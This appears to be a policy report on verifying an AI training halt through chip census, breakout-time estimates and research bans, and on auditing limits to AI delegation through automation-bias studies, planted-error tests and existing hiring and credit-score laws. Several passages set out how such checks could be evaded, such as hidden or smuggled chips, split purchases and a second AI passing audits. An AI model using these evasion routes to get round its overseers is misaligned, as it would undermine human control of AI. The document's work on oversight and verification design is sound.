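A registry doesn't help inspectors find chips that nobody has registered. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, analysts can still find most undeclared sites of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if the owners make no effort to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is visible from space. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more places to check. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts.

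The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But they would also have to find facilities that governments were actively hiding, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that such a facility could escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a site at the upper end of that range would be hard to hide.

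Ownership records limit how big a hidden project could be. In one count of about 20 million AI chips, Epoch AI traced nearly 16 million to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work will account for much of the remainder but leave perhaps a million chips without a known owner. Most of those are probably doing ordinary commercial work in many different places, but a hidden project would need only a small share of them.

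Smuggled chips make the records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute. Part of the trade sometimes shows up in customs data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. If China joined a halt, it could declare these chips, but American inspectors would have no complete sales records to check the declaration against.

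Governments would need to search for hidden chips only once if every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, because the hidden stock could not grow. Inspectors could spend the first years of an agreement on that search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several methods, including having suppliers of other data-centre equipment disclose their customers and having inspectors compare buildings with their plans to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

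Delay makes the search harder. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. He thinks wide proliferation of the hardware may be irreversible. Chips concentrated in a few hidden facilities would be easier to bring back under control if the government concerned were willing to cooperate.

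### Improving the models that exist

Companies can also improve a model after its initial training run by training it further on a small amount of carefully chosen material or by letting it work longer on each question, as "reasoning" models do. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such methods could undermine laws that single out models by the size of their initial training run. If companies no longer needed huge runs to make progress, regulators would have to watch more developers using a wider range of methods.

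Epoch AI's research collection *AI software progress* includes two findings that support Caputo. On some benchmarks, reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the Transformer had. OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. But these techniques have added to the gains from scale without replacing them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed the compute behind frontier language models growing fivefold a year, and Astra appears to have been an enormous training run.

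Under a halt, further training of existing models and longer reasoning would be among the few legal or nearly legal ways to make progress. The treaty limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. On the assumptions used earlier, 16 unmonitored chips would reach that limit in six months, and inspectors would have little chance of noticing. Longer reasoning needs no training. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful, so anyone who has its weights can run it on a problem for as long as they can pay for the electricity.

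Barnett answers that a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of reasoning will need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That works for heavy use but not for small gains accumulated in many places. Caputo proposes that regulators require more transparency and monitor other inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms. The inference-only chips in a hardwired pause could not be used for further training but would still allow longer reasoning. Checks on large training runs cannot freeze AI at its present level of usefulness, because they can prevent only the jumps that require such runs.

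### Limits on research

Counting chips cannot stop people from finding better methods, so the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or, like work on distributed training, make the halt harder to verify. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research.

Research is harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher, who helped write the treaty, cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail in big ones. Inspectors might therefore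 detect work on a new method only when researchers test it at a larger scale.

Scher's paper, from June 2026, lists 28 measures for checking or supporting such a ban. Eight deal with secret projects and include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations, such as OpenAI, that are known to have the necessary skills. Resident auditors could work inside them, AI tools could screen their code, and monitoring software could record what employees do on their computers. Five check how known chips are used, and the last three aim to keep research methods and research-capable AI systems from spreading. Scher concedes that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense.

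Many of these measures have precedents. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept a resident inspector at every American nuclear power plant. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview staff, and member states can demand an inspection of any site at short notice. No state has ever demanded one, which suggests that a legal right may do little if governments fear the political consequences of using it.

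The main argument that a ban could work is the number of people involved. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands. A government would struggle to recruit many of the best for a secret programme without colleagues noticing their absence. Most people also obey the law, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative.

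With these measures, verifying a halt begins to resemble the intrusive supervision that a halt was supposed to avoid. An inspector looking for forbidden research has to examine records, watch people work and question them, as does an inspector checking whether a manager really reviews an AI system's decisions. The scale is very different for now, because relatively few people work in frontier research, while delegation can happen in any office. But one of the measures would remove that difference by scanning the questions people put to AI models, and the answers, for signs of research. Since a few chips are enough to run a model, Scher says the scanning would have to cover virtually all relevant clusters to give much confidence, which would put ordinary users under surveillance too. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression.

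### How much doubt is tolerable

Even very thorough inspections would leave some doubt, and governments have disagreed before about how much doubt they could accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Only underground tests required inspectors on the ground, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

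Both numbers were political judgements, not scientific findings. More inspections would have given Washington more assurance but Moscow more reason to fear espionage, and each government weighed one against the other. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same choice in deciding how many data centres inspectors could enter, or how many unexplained chips to overlook.

Inspecting data centres risks exposing secrets because the same chips may serve banks, laboratories and intelligence agencies. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI would help analysts spot violations, but also extract secrets from inspection data, including data collected years earlier. An article in War on the Rocks proposes designing inspections so that the inspected country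 can confirm what information leaves the site. Whether this would work against a determined government is still unknown.

Barnett points to a more encouraging precedent in the later START treaties. The two superpowers deeply distrusted each other but accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites because both wanted the agreement. A government that wants a halt badly enough can tolerate some doubt about compliance, provided it would discover a serious violation in time to respond.

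### How long training stays easy to check

In arms control, breakout time is how long a violator would need to reach a forbidden capability. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For a training halt, the equivalent is the time a hidden facility would need to train a forbidden model. If training takes four years, inspectors can miss the site several times and still find it before the run ends.

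With today's methods, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years to repeat Astra's training. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a run started at the same site one year from now could take 16 months, and one started two years from now could take five. The next table shows how long governments would have before the breakout time fell below one year. The second row applies to a model that needs ten times Astra's compute, or to a hidden site with only 1,000 H100-equivalents training a model equal to Astra.

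| What the hidden site would have to do | Efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Astra with 10,000 chips | 3.4 years | 15 months | 7 months |
| Train a model ten times larger in compute, or repeat Astra with 1,000 chips | 9 years | 3.3 years | 19 months |

If a halt began now, checks on frontier training would therefore stay fairly easy for somewhere between seven months and nine years. The upper end depends on a good early census, close control of new chips and a research ban that most people obey. There would be no such period for runs near the treaty's much lower limit, but with present methods runs that small would not produce a model near the frontier.

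Nobody knows exactly when the margin will run out. Barnett stresses that there is no clear point of no return, so he wants governments to start tracking chips now, whether or not they ever decide on a halt. He and Scher both worry most about AI systems that can do AI research themselves. Today a secret project needs both chips and scarce experts, who may reveal it. Once AI can replace those experts, the project would need only chips, and algorithms could improve much faster than any rate in the table.

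## What a limit on delegation would say and what an inspector could see

How lawmakers write a limit on delegation partly determines what an inspector could see. Unlike a halt on training, such a limit gives inspectors no chips to count. Lawmakers could reserve certain decisions for people, require a person to approve every decision, cap what AI may spend or command without supervision, or limit the share of an institution's decisions that AI makes.

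### Four ways to write the rule

A law might reserve certain decisions for humans, such as prison sentences, orders to fire weapons and changes to interest rates. Inspectors would count the reserved decisions that AI had made, and even one would be a violation. To prove compliance, the institution would produce a document in which a named person gives reasons for each decision. But AI may have written those reasons. It may also have determined the decision earlier, by choosing the three options a minister saw.

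In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) favours reserving high-impact government decisions for people even if AI would choose better, because people lose the ability to deliberate when they stop doing it. The evidence is a simulation, which illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. Sahoo also imagines a future in which elections continue but representatives ratify whatever the algorithms recommend. An inspector in that future could still find records showing that people made every reserved decision.

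Mandatory sign-off covers far more decisions. AI may prepare each one, but a person must approve it before it takes effect. Inspectors would compare the number of decisions with the number of approvals, using a log of who approved each decision and when. They could confirm from the log that someone clicked a button, but not that the person read the file.

A cap on spending might let an AI purchasing system place orders of up to $5,000 without asking a manager. An army could limit how many drones one AI system may direct without an officer. Inspectors would add up the money or equipment under unsupervised AI control. Spending is the easiest to check, because banks and suppliers keep their own records of every payment. A company could still evade the cap by splitting a $50,000 purchase into ten orders, or by having an employee approve a thousand payments at once and reporting them all as supervised.

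A ceiling on AI's share would apply to the institution as a whole. A bank might have to have humans make at least half of its decisions and keep a register that labels each decision as human or AI. If all decisions count equally, the bank could meet the ceiling by letting AI decide 1,000 mortgages while its staff decided 1,000 orders for stationery. It could also label every decision with a human signature as human. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring both unsupervised AI spending and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. A government would need such measures before it could cap either.

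An institution can satisfy any of these four rules on paper by getting a person to sign, so nominal human approval is the main difficulty for all of them.

### Why advice and decisions look alike

Suppose two loan officers use the same software. It recommends refusing an application, and both click "agree". One has read the file and would have refused the loan anyway, while the other hasn't opened it. The software advised one officer and decided for the other, but the bank's log contains the same entry for both.

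An inspector might look instead at how often each officer disagrees with the software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) warns that override rates are a misleading sign of good oversight. Suppose 3% of the recommendations are wrong. An officer who checks every file and rejects only the 3% that are wrong approves 97%, but so does an officer who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random, letting through nearly all the errors. A legal minimum for overrides would only encourage staff to reject good recommendations.

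The 97% figure comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands but also takes the high rate as a sign that review can become habitual. The approval rate alone cannot separate these explanations.

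Recording how long each file stays open would expose a reviewer who approves a case every two seconds, but a reviewer who knew about the timer could leave the file open without reading it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish being informed from being in control. When a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", that person normally receives information and does nothing. Similarly, a caseworker can see every recommendation without controlling any of them.

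Sign-off may even be the wrong thing to require. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person can be a required step in every decision and still provide no real oversight. A supervisor who watches the system and can stop it may provide more, despite taking no part in most decisions, but an inspector who counted signatures would rate that arrangement lower.

### How often people overrule wrong advice

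Researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and observe what an office log does not show. They usually use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let 238 of them consult an AI assistant as much as they liked. Without telling them, the researchers set the assistant to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others. When participants consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they overruled it only 20.2% of the time.

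Participants without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so they did worse with bad advice than with none. Access to the assistant also raised their confidence in their answers by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong. A reviewer's sincere assurance that they checked a decision is therefore weak evidence that they checked it well.

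In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They still followed most of the AI's wrong answers, but they overruled 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% for participants who had neither payment nor feedback. A 30-second time limit, tested separately, lowered accuracy but barely changed how often people followed wrong answers.

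*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which feedback also mattered. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI system. If they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a record of good advice 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Many offices resemble the version without feedback. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a benefit may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

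Anthropic has tested human review on a task closer to office work than puzzles are. According to the website Hyrax, human testers reviewing commands in Claude Code stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this kind of decline approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A separate AI classifier stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands.

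In August 2026 Anthropic made that automated check the default for most of its subscription plans. It reports that the change also lets teams complete about 25% more work, measured in code changes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people using the tool more, but the case shows unusually clearly how delegation can happen, since the human check was failing, an automated one did better, and removing the person saved time.

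More encouragingly, Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, although they approve almost every individual command. People may review a few substantial proposals much more seriously than many small ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

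Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not always enough. In an older experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

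Other studies found a smaller effect or none. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their real work found weaker evidence or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from West Point, the US military academy, with one from the general public, and measured automation bias at 9.0% in one and 3.9% in the other. Participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, so its advice influenced them only if they changed their minds.

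An office could copy that procedure and record the caseworker's own decision before the software revealed its recommendation. An inspector could then measure how often a wrong suggestion overturns a correct human judgement, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes. The procedure would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save, and a caseworker in a hurry could enter a careless first answer, knowing the software would supply another.

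### Green's critique and the replies

Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require meaningful human input. Green objects that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. Worse, having a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. Green would instead make the institution responsible by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before adopting it.

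Wilson and colleagues agree, and cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and there were gains in creative ones. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person reduced performance. If that pattern holds, human review will look more like an expense that introduces mistakes as the models improve. The reason to keep a reviewer would then be less to improve accuracy than to preserve people's ability to take the decision back. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it does not preserve that ability either.

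Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when conditions are bad, and that employers can change those conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the case, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and suitable intentions. If a manager punishes every delay, a caseworker may be able to overrule the software only in theory.

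*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns similar ideas into rules for employers. Training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and no one's career should suffer because they completed fewer cases after overruling it. These rules address the pressure on overseers, who often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Green's comments to the *Financial Times* (reported by Hindi, 2025, in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Explanations from the software are a less reliable remedy, since the medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

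An inspector could use documents to check several of these conditions, including caseloads, training and the rules for bonuses, but not whether staff pay attention or what they intend. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, therefore contrast two kinds of inspection. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that staff have had training and that the system has a stop button, or run an empirical test to find out whether staff notice bad outputs and correct them. They consider checklists cheap but possibly ineffective, and tests informative but expensive. Green's demand for evidence also points towards testing.

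### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

In a hypothetical benefits office, AI recommends whether to pay each claim and a caseworker approves the recommendation. An auditor secretly inserts 20 wrong recommendations among the real ones, each with an error the caseworker could find in the file, such as an income above the legal limit. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of such errors would catch 16 on average, and a nominal reviewer who catches 10% would catch two.

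Chance could shift either number, but rarely by enough to confuse the two reviewers. If the pass mark is ten and each error is an independent chance to notice something, the results are as follows:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Expected catches out of 20 | Chance of catching at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (nominal reviewer) | 2 | less than 0.001% |
| 20% (Shaw and Nave, no payment or feedback) | 4 | 0.3% |
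| 42% (Shaw and Nave, with payment and feedback) | 8 | 31% |
| 80% (careful reviewer) | 16 | 99.9% |

The test separates careful reviewers from nominal ones very well, but it is less decisive about people in between, who may be common. The auditor would need about 65 planted errors to tell a reviewer who catches 40% of errors from one who catches 60%, with a 5% risk of a mistake in either direction. Lawmakers would also have to decide how high the catch rate must be for a decision to count as human, which no experiment can settle.

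The auditor must also check whether the caseworker accepts correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors. The planted errors have to be rare, because a sudden run of mistakes would alert the caseworker. If one recommendation in 50 is a planted error, the test takes 1,000 cases, or five weeks for someone who handles 40 a day. The auditor has to intercept every planted error the caseworker approves before a real claimant loses money.

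The office could also cheat by giving the caseworker a second AI system to look for the first one's mistakes. If that system were as good as Anthropic's classifier, it would catch about 18 of the 20 errors, more than the careful reviewer. Claimants might get better decisions and the office would pass its audit, but the limit on delegation would have failed completely. To rule this out, the auditor would have to watch the caseworker at work or control all the software on the caseworker's computer.

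Planted errors work only where the auditor knows the right answer, such as whether a claimant's income is above the limit. There is no agreed answer to which industry a ministry should support or which company an investment fund should buy, so an auditor cannot plant an obvious mistake in those decisions. Langer and colleagues raise a similar problem with fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The audit is therefore best suited to routine decisions, but much of people's influence over the economy and the state lies in decisions that call for judgement.

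### From one office to a country

Auditing one office is manageable, but suppose a country has 10,000 offices making similar decisions, and each test takes an auditor two weeks to prepare, run and score. Testing every office once a year would take more than 400 full-time auditors. A rich country could afford that for its benefits system, but it would also need tests for lending, hiring, policing and every other field the limit covers. Auditors would have to keep retesting, because a new manager, a heavier caseload or a software update could change how carefully people review the AI's output. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often such tests should be repeated, or how far results from one setting apply to another.

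Sampling would cost much less. With a random sample of 400 offices, auditors could estimate the share with nominal approval to within about five percentage points, and fewer than 20 auditors could do the work in a year. The government could learn whether its rule was working, but would not identify most of the offices that broke the rule. It would also need a reliable list of the offices that used AI, including those where staff quietly pasted cases into a chatbot.

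Laboratory results would be a poor substitute for access to the office. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a randomised trial that researchers have to evaluate AI for legal work in the setting where people use it. But an auditor in a real office needs permission to alter the software's recommendations and read confidential files. A manager will usually have to arrange this, and could warn the staff. A government can force its own agencies to cooperate and can legally require private companies to give access, though companies would object to letting outsiders feed false information into their systems.

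The method is almost unusable between rival states. An inspector can count chips in a data centre without interfering with their work. But to test delegation in a foreign ministry, the inspector would have to insert mistakes into its decisions and watch how officials responded. It is hard to imagine the United States or China allowing this in a tax office, let alone a military command. A government could test its own officials and publish the results, but its rival would have to trust both the list of offices tested and the scores.

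Insiders could still report violations. A clerk who approves 600 cases a day knows that nobody is reading them and might tell a journalist or a foreign government. Such a report could expose a particular ministry, but it could not show that thousands of other offices were following the rule.

### Measuring disempowerment itself

Governments could track whether people are losing influence overall instead of checking decisions one by one. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Some would need little more than existing statistics, but others have the same problem as the audits.

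| Proposed indicator | Could anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes, from national accounts |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Only roughly, since national accounts have no such category |
| Wealth in AI-heavy industries compared with human-centred ones | Partly, once someone decides which industries belong in each group |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | No, because signatures do not reveal who decided |
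| Unsupervised AI spending | Only where companies label payments that AI makes |
| Share of widely consumed content that people create | Roughly, by sampling, with errors in detecting AI's work |
| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Roughly, through surveys |
| Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Yes, since laws are public, but lawyers wrote incomprehensible laws long before AI |
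| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Partly in open institutions, hardly at all in secret ones |
| How well democratic mechanisms still influence policy | Partly, by comparing votes and opinion polls with what governments do |

Payment records offer the best chance of a new and useful measure of delegation. If banks gave AI systems their own accounts or payment codes, a government could see how much money the systems spent without a person approving each purchase. Once a cap or tax depended on these records, companies would have a reason to avoid identifying purchases as made by AI, so the figures would probably be most accurate before any limit came into force.

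Broad economic statistics are harder for a single office to falsify, but they respond late. Labour's share of GDP might stay level for years while managers kept their salaries and approved whatever AI recommended. It could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how changes in one field affect another, for example through AI's part in lobbying. They leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and when the loss of influence becomes critical. Until someone answers those questions, a government could watch an indicator fall without knowing whether it had reached a dangerous level.

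## How existing rules on automated decisions have worked

Existing laws on decisions made with software offer some evidence of how hard delegation is to audit, though none of them caps delegation across a whole economy. New York City makes employers test hiring software for bias, the European Union gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, and several countries make public bodies list the AI they use. Anyone enforcing such a law first has to find out where software influences decisions, and the results so far are mostly poor.

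Some of these failures come from vague wording, which lets an organisation conclude that a law does not apply to it, and others from weak enforcement, when nobody checks whether organisations comply. Governments can correct both by redrafting the law or hiring inspectors. A failure shows a limit of verification itself only if inspectors could not have observed the relevant fact even with a clear law and plenty of staff.

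### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

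The audit compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a very low ratio as long as it publishes the figure.

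The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one be covered, because the other's recruiters give the score less weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it.

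*Null Compliance* (2024) shows how this discretion affects outside checks. In autumn 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for the required documents as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had published a report.

The researchers found no report from about 95% of the employers, but they could not say that any of these employers was breaking the law. An employer with no report might use no such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. The study's title refers to this situation,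 in which a missing report does not show whether an employer broke the law, because outsiders don't know whether it had to publish one.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. By November 2024, they had spent hundreds of hours and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports came from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. That comparison overstates the gap, since not all such software scores or ranks people. The researchers also had to save copies of what they found, because employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address and the city kept no central collection.

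Employers seem to have published mostly favorable audits. *Null Compliance* counted 386 impact ratios in the published audits, of which nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has reason to withhold a bad result, because the fine for one continuing violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

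### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also called the city's complaints line to report fictitious cases, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

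Both failures come from weak enforcement. The city's reviewers missed the evidence for the 17 potential violations, which was on public websites. The review was also an easy test, because its 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. It could not catch employers that used a hiring tool and published nothing.

DCWP relied on complaints to find those employers. This is a weak method here, because a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that software ranked the applications. *Null Compliance* described the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

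Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP accepted ten of the state audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their own firm offers such bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring because it had barely looked for any in two years.

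Under a new commissioner, DCWP has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and for a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. The department is also pursuing hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, so it is unclear how much of this effort will go into policing hiring software.

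Even without enforcement, the law seems to have reduced delegation somewhat. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers avoided the tools, and in *Null Compliance* one company said it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Nobody has counted such employers. They are presumably the cautious ones, so the firms most willing to break the rule are still using the software.

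A determined inspector with access to contracts, software settings and applicants' scores could learn much more than DCWP did, and could establish that an employer ranks candidates by machine. Proving that the ranking counted for more than anything else would be harder, because a recruiter who sees a score before reading a CV may not know how much the score mattered. The city's rules give little help with this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

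### When a credit score counts as a decision

The same question arose in European law in a case about a loan. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. National data protection authorities check compliance, and people can take those authorities to court. The word "solely" seems to encourage nominal human approval, since a bank could have a clerk sign every refusal and say that a person decided.

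SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the agency what it knew about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the details a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In 2018 she complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. The authority sided with SCHUFA, and she sued.

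In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. They also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

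This approach avoids much of the difficulty of telling advice from decisions. The judges could look at what happened to people with low scores, without needing to know what a loan officer was thinking. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, stresses that the conclusion rests on this factual finding. The legal status of a score therefore depends on how banks use it, and a court considering another tool would need new evidence about that tool's users.

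An inspector could test whether a score determines outcomes by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose a bank's lowest acceptable score is 600. Applicants who score 598 and 602 are nearly identical on average, so staff who judged each case on its merits would approve both groups at similar rates. If the bank approves 5% of those just below 600 and 90% of those just above, the score is determining the outcome, even if a person formally makes each decision. The inspector needs only the scores and outcomes, and a few hundred cases near the cut-off would be enough to rule out chance.

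The comparison works only for a score with a cut-off, and many newer AI systems instead write a separate recommendation for each case. When approvals rise smoothly as scores increase, it also cannot show whether staff follow the score blindly or agree with it for good reasons. But it would expose one common type of nominal approval without anyone having to watch staff work.

The ruling made scores of this kind unlawful, even if nobody complains, unless one of the exceptions applies. People who are scored can demand meaningful information about how the agency calculates their score. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's existing law on credit scoring provided a valid exception. Because many lenders use SCHUFA's scores, a rule for this one company affects a very large number of decisions. But the ruling came more than five years after the complaint, and most people refused a loan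 will not spend that long in court.

### Newer laws that nobody has tested

Recent American laws rely on similarly vague words. Colorado has passed a law on automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions, including those about jobs. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes an October hearing on the rules for applying the law, where witnesses questioned when a system materially influences a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

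Connecticut's new law covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, defined as one that meaningfully alters the outcome. To apply that definition literally, an inspector would have to know what the employer would have decided without the software, which nobody can observe for a single job application. The employer could estimate the software's effect over many applications by having recruiters judge some of them without seeing its output. As Sheppard describes the law, it requires employers to notify applicants but doesn't require such an experiment.

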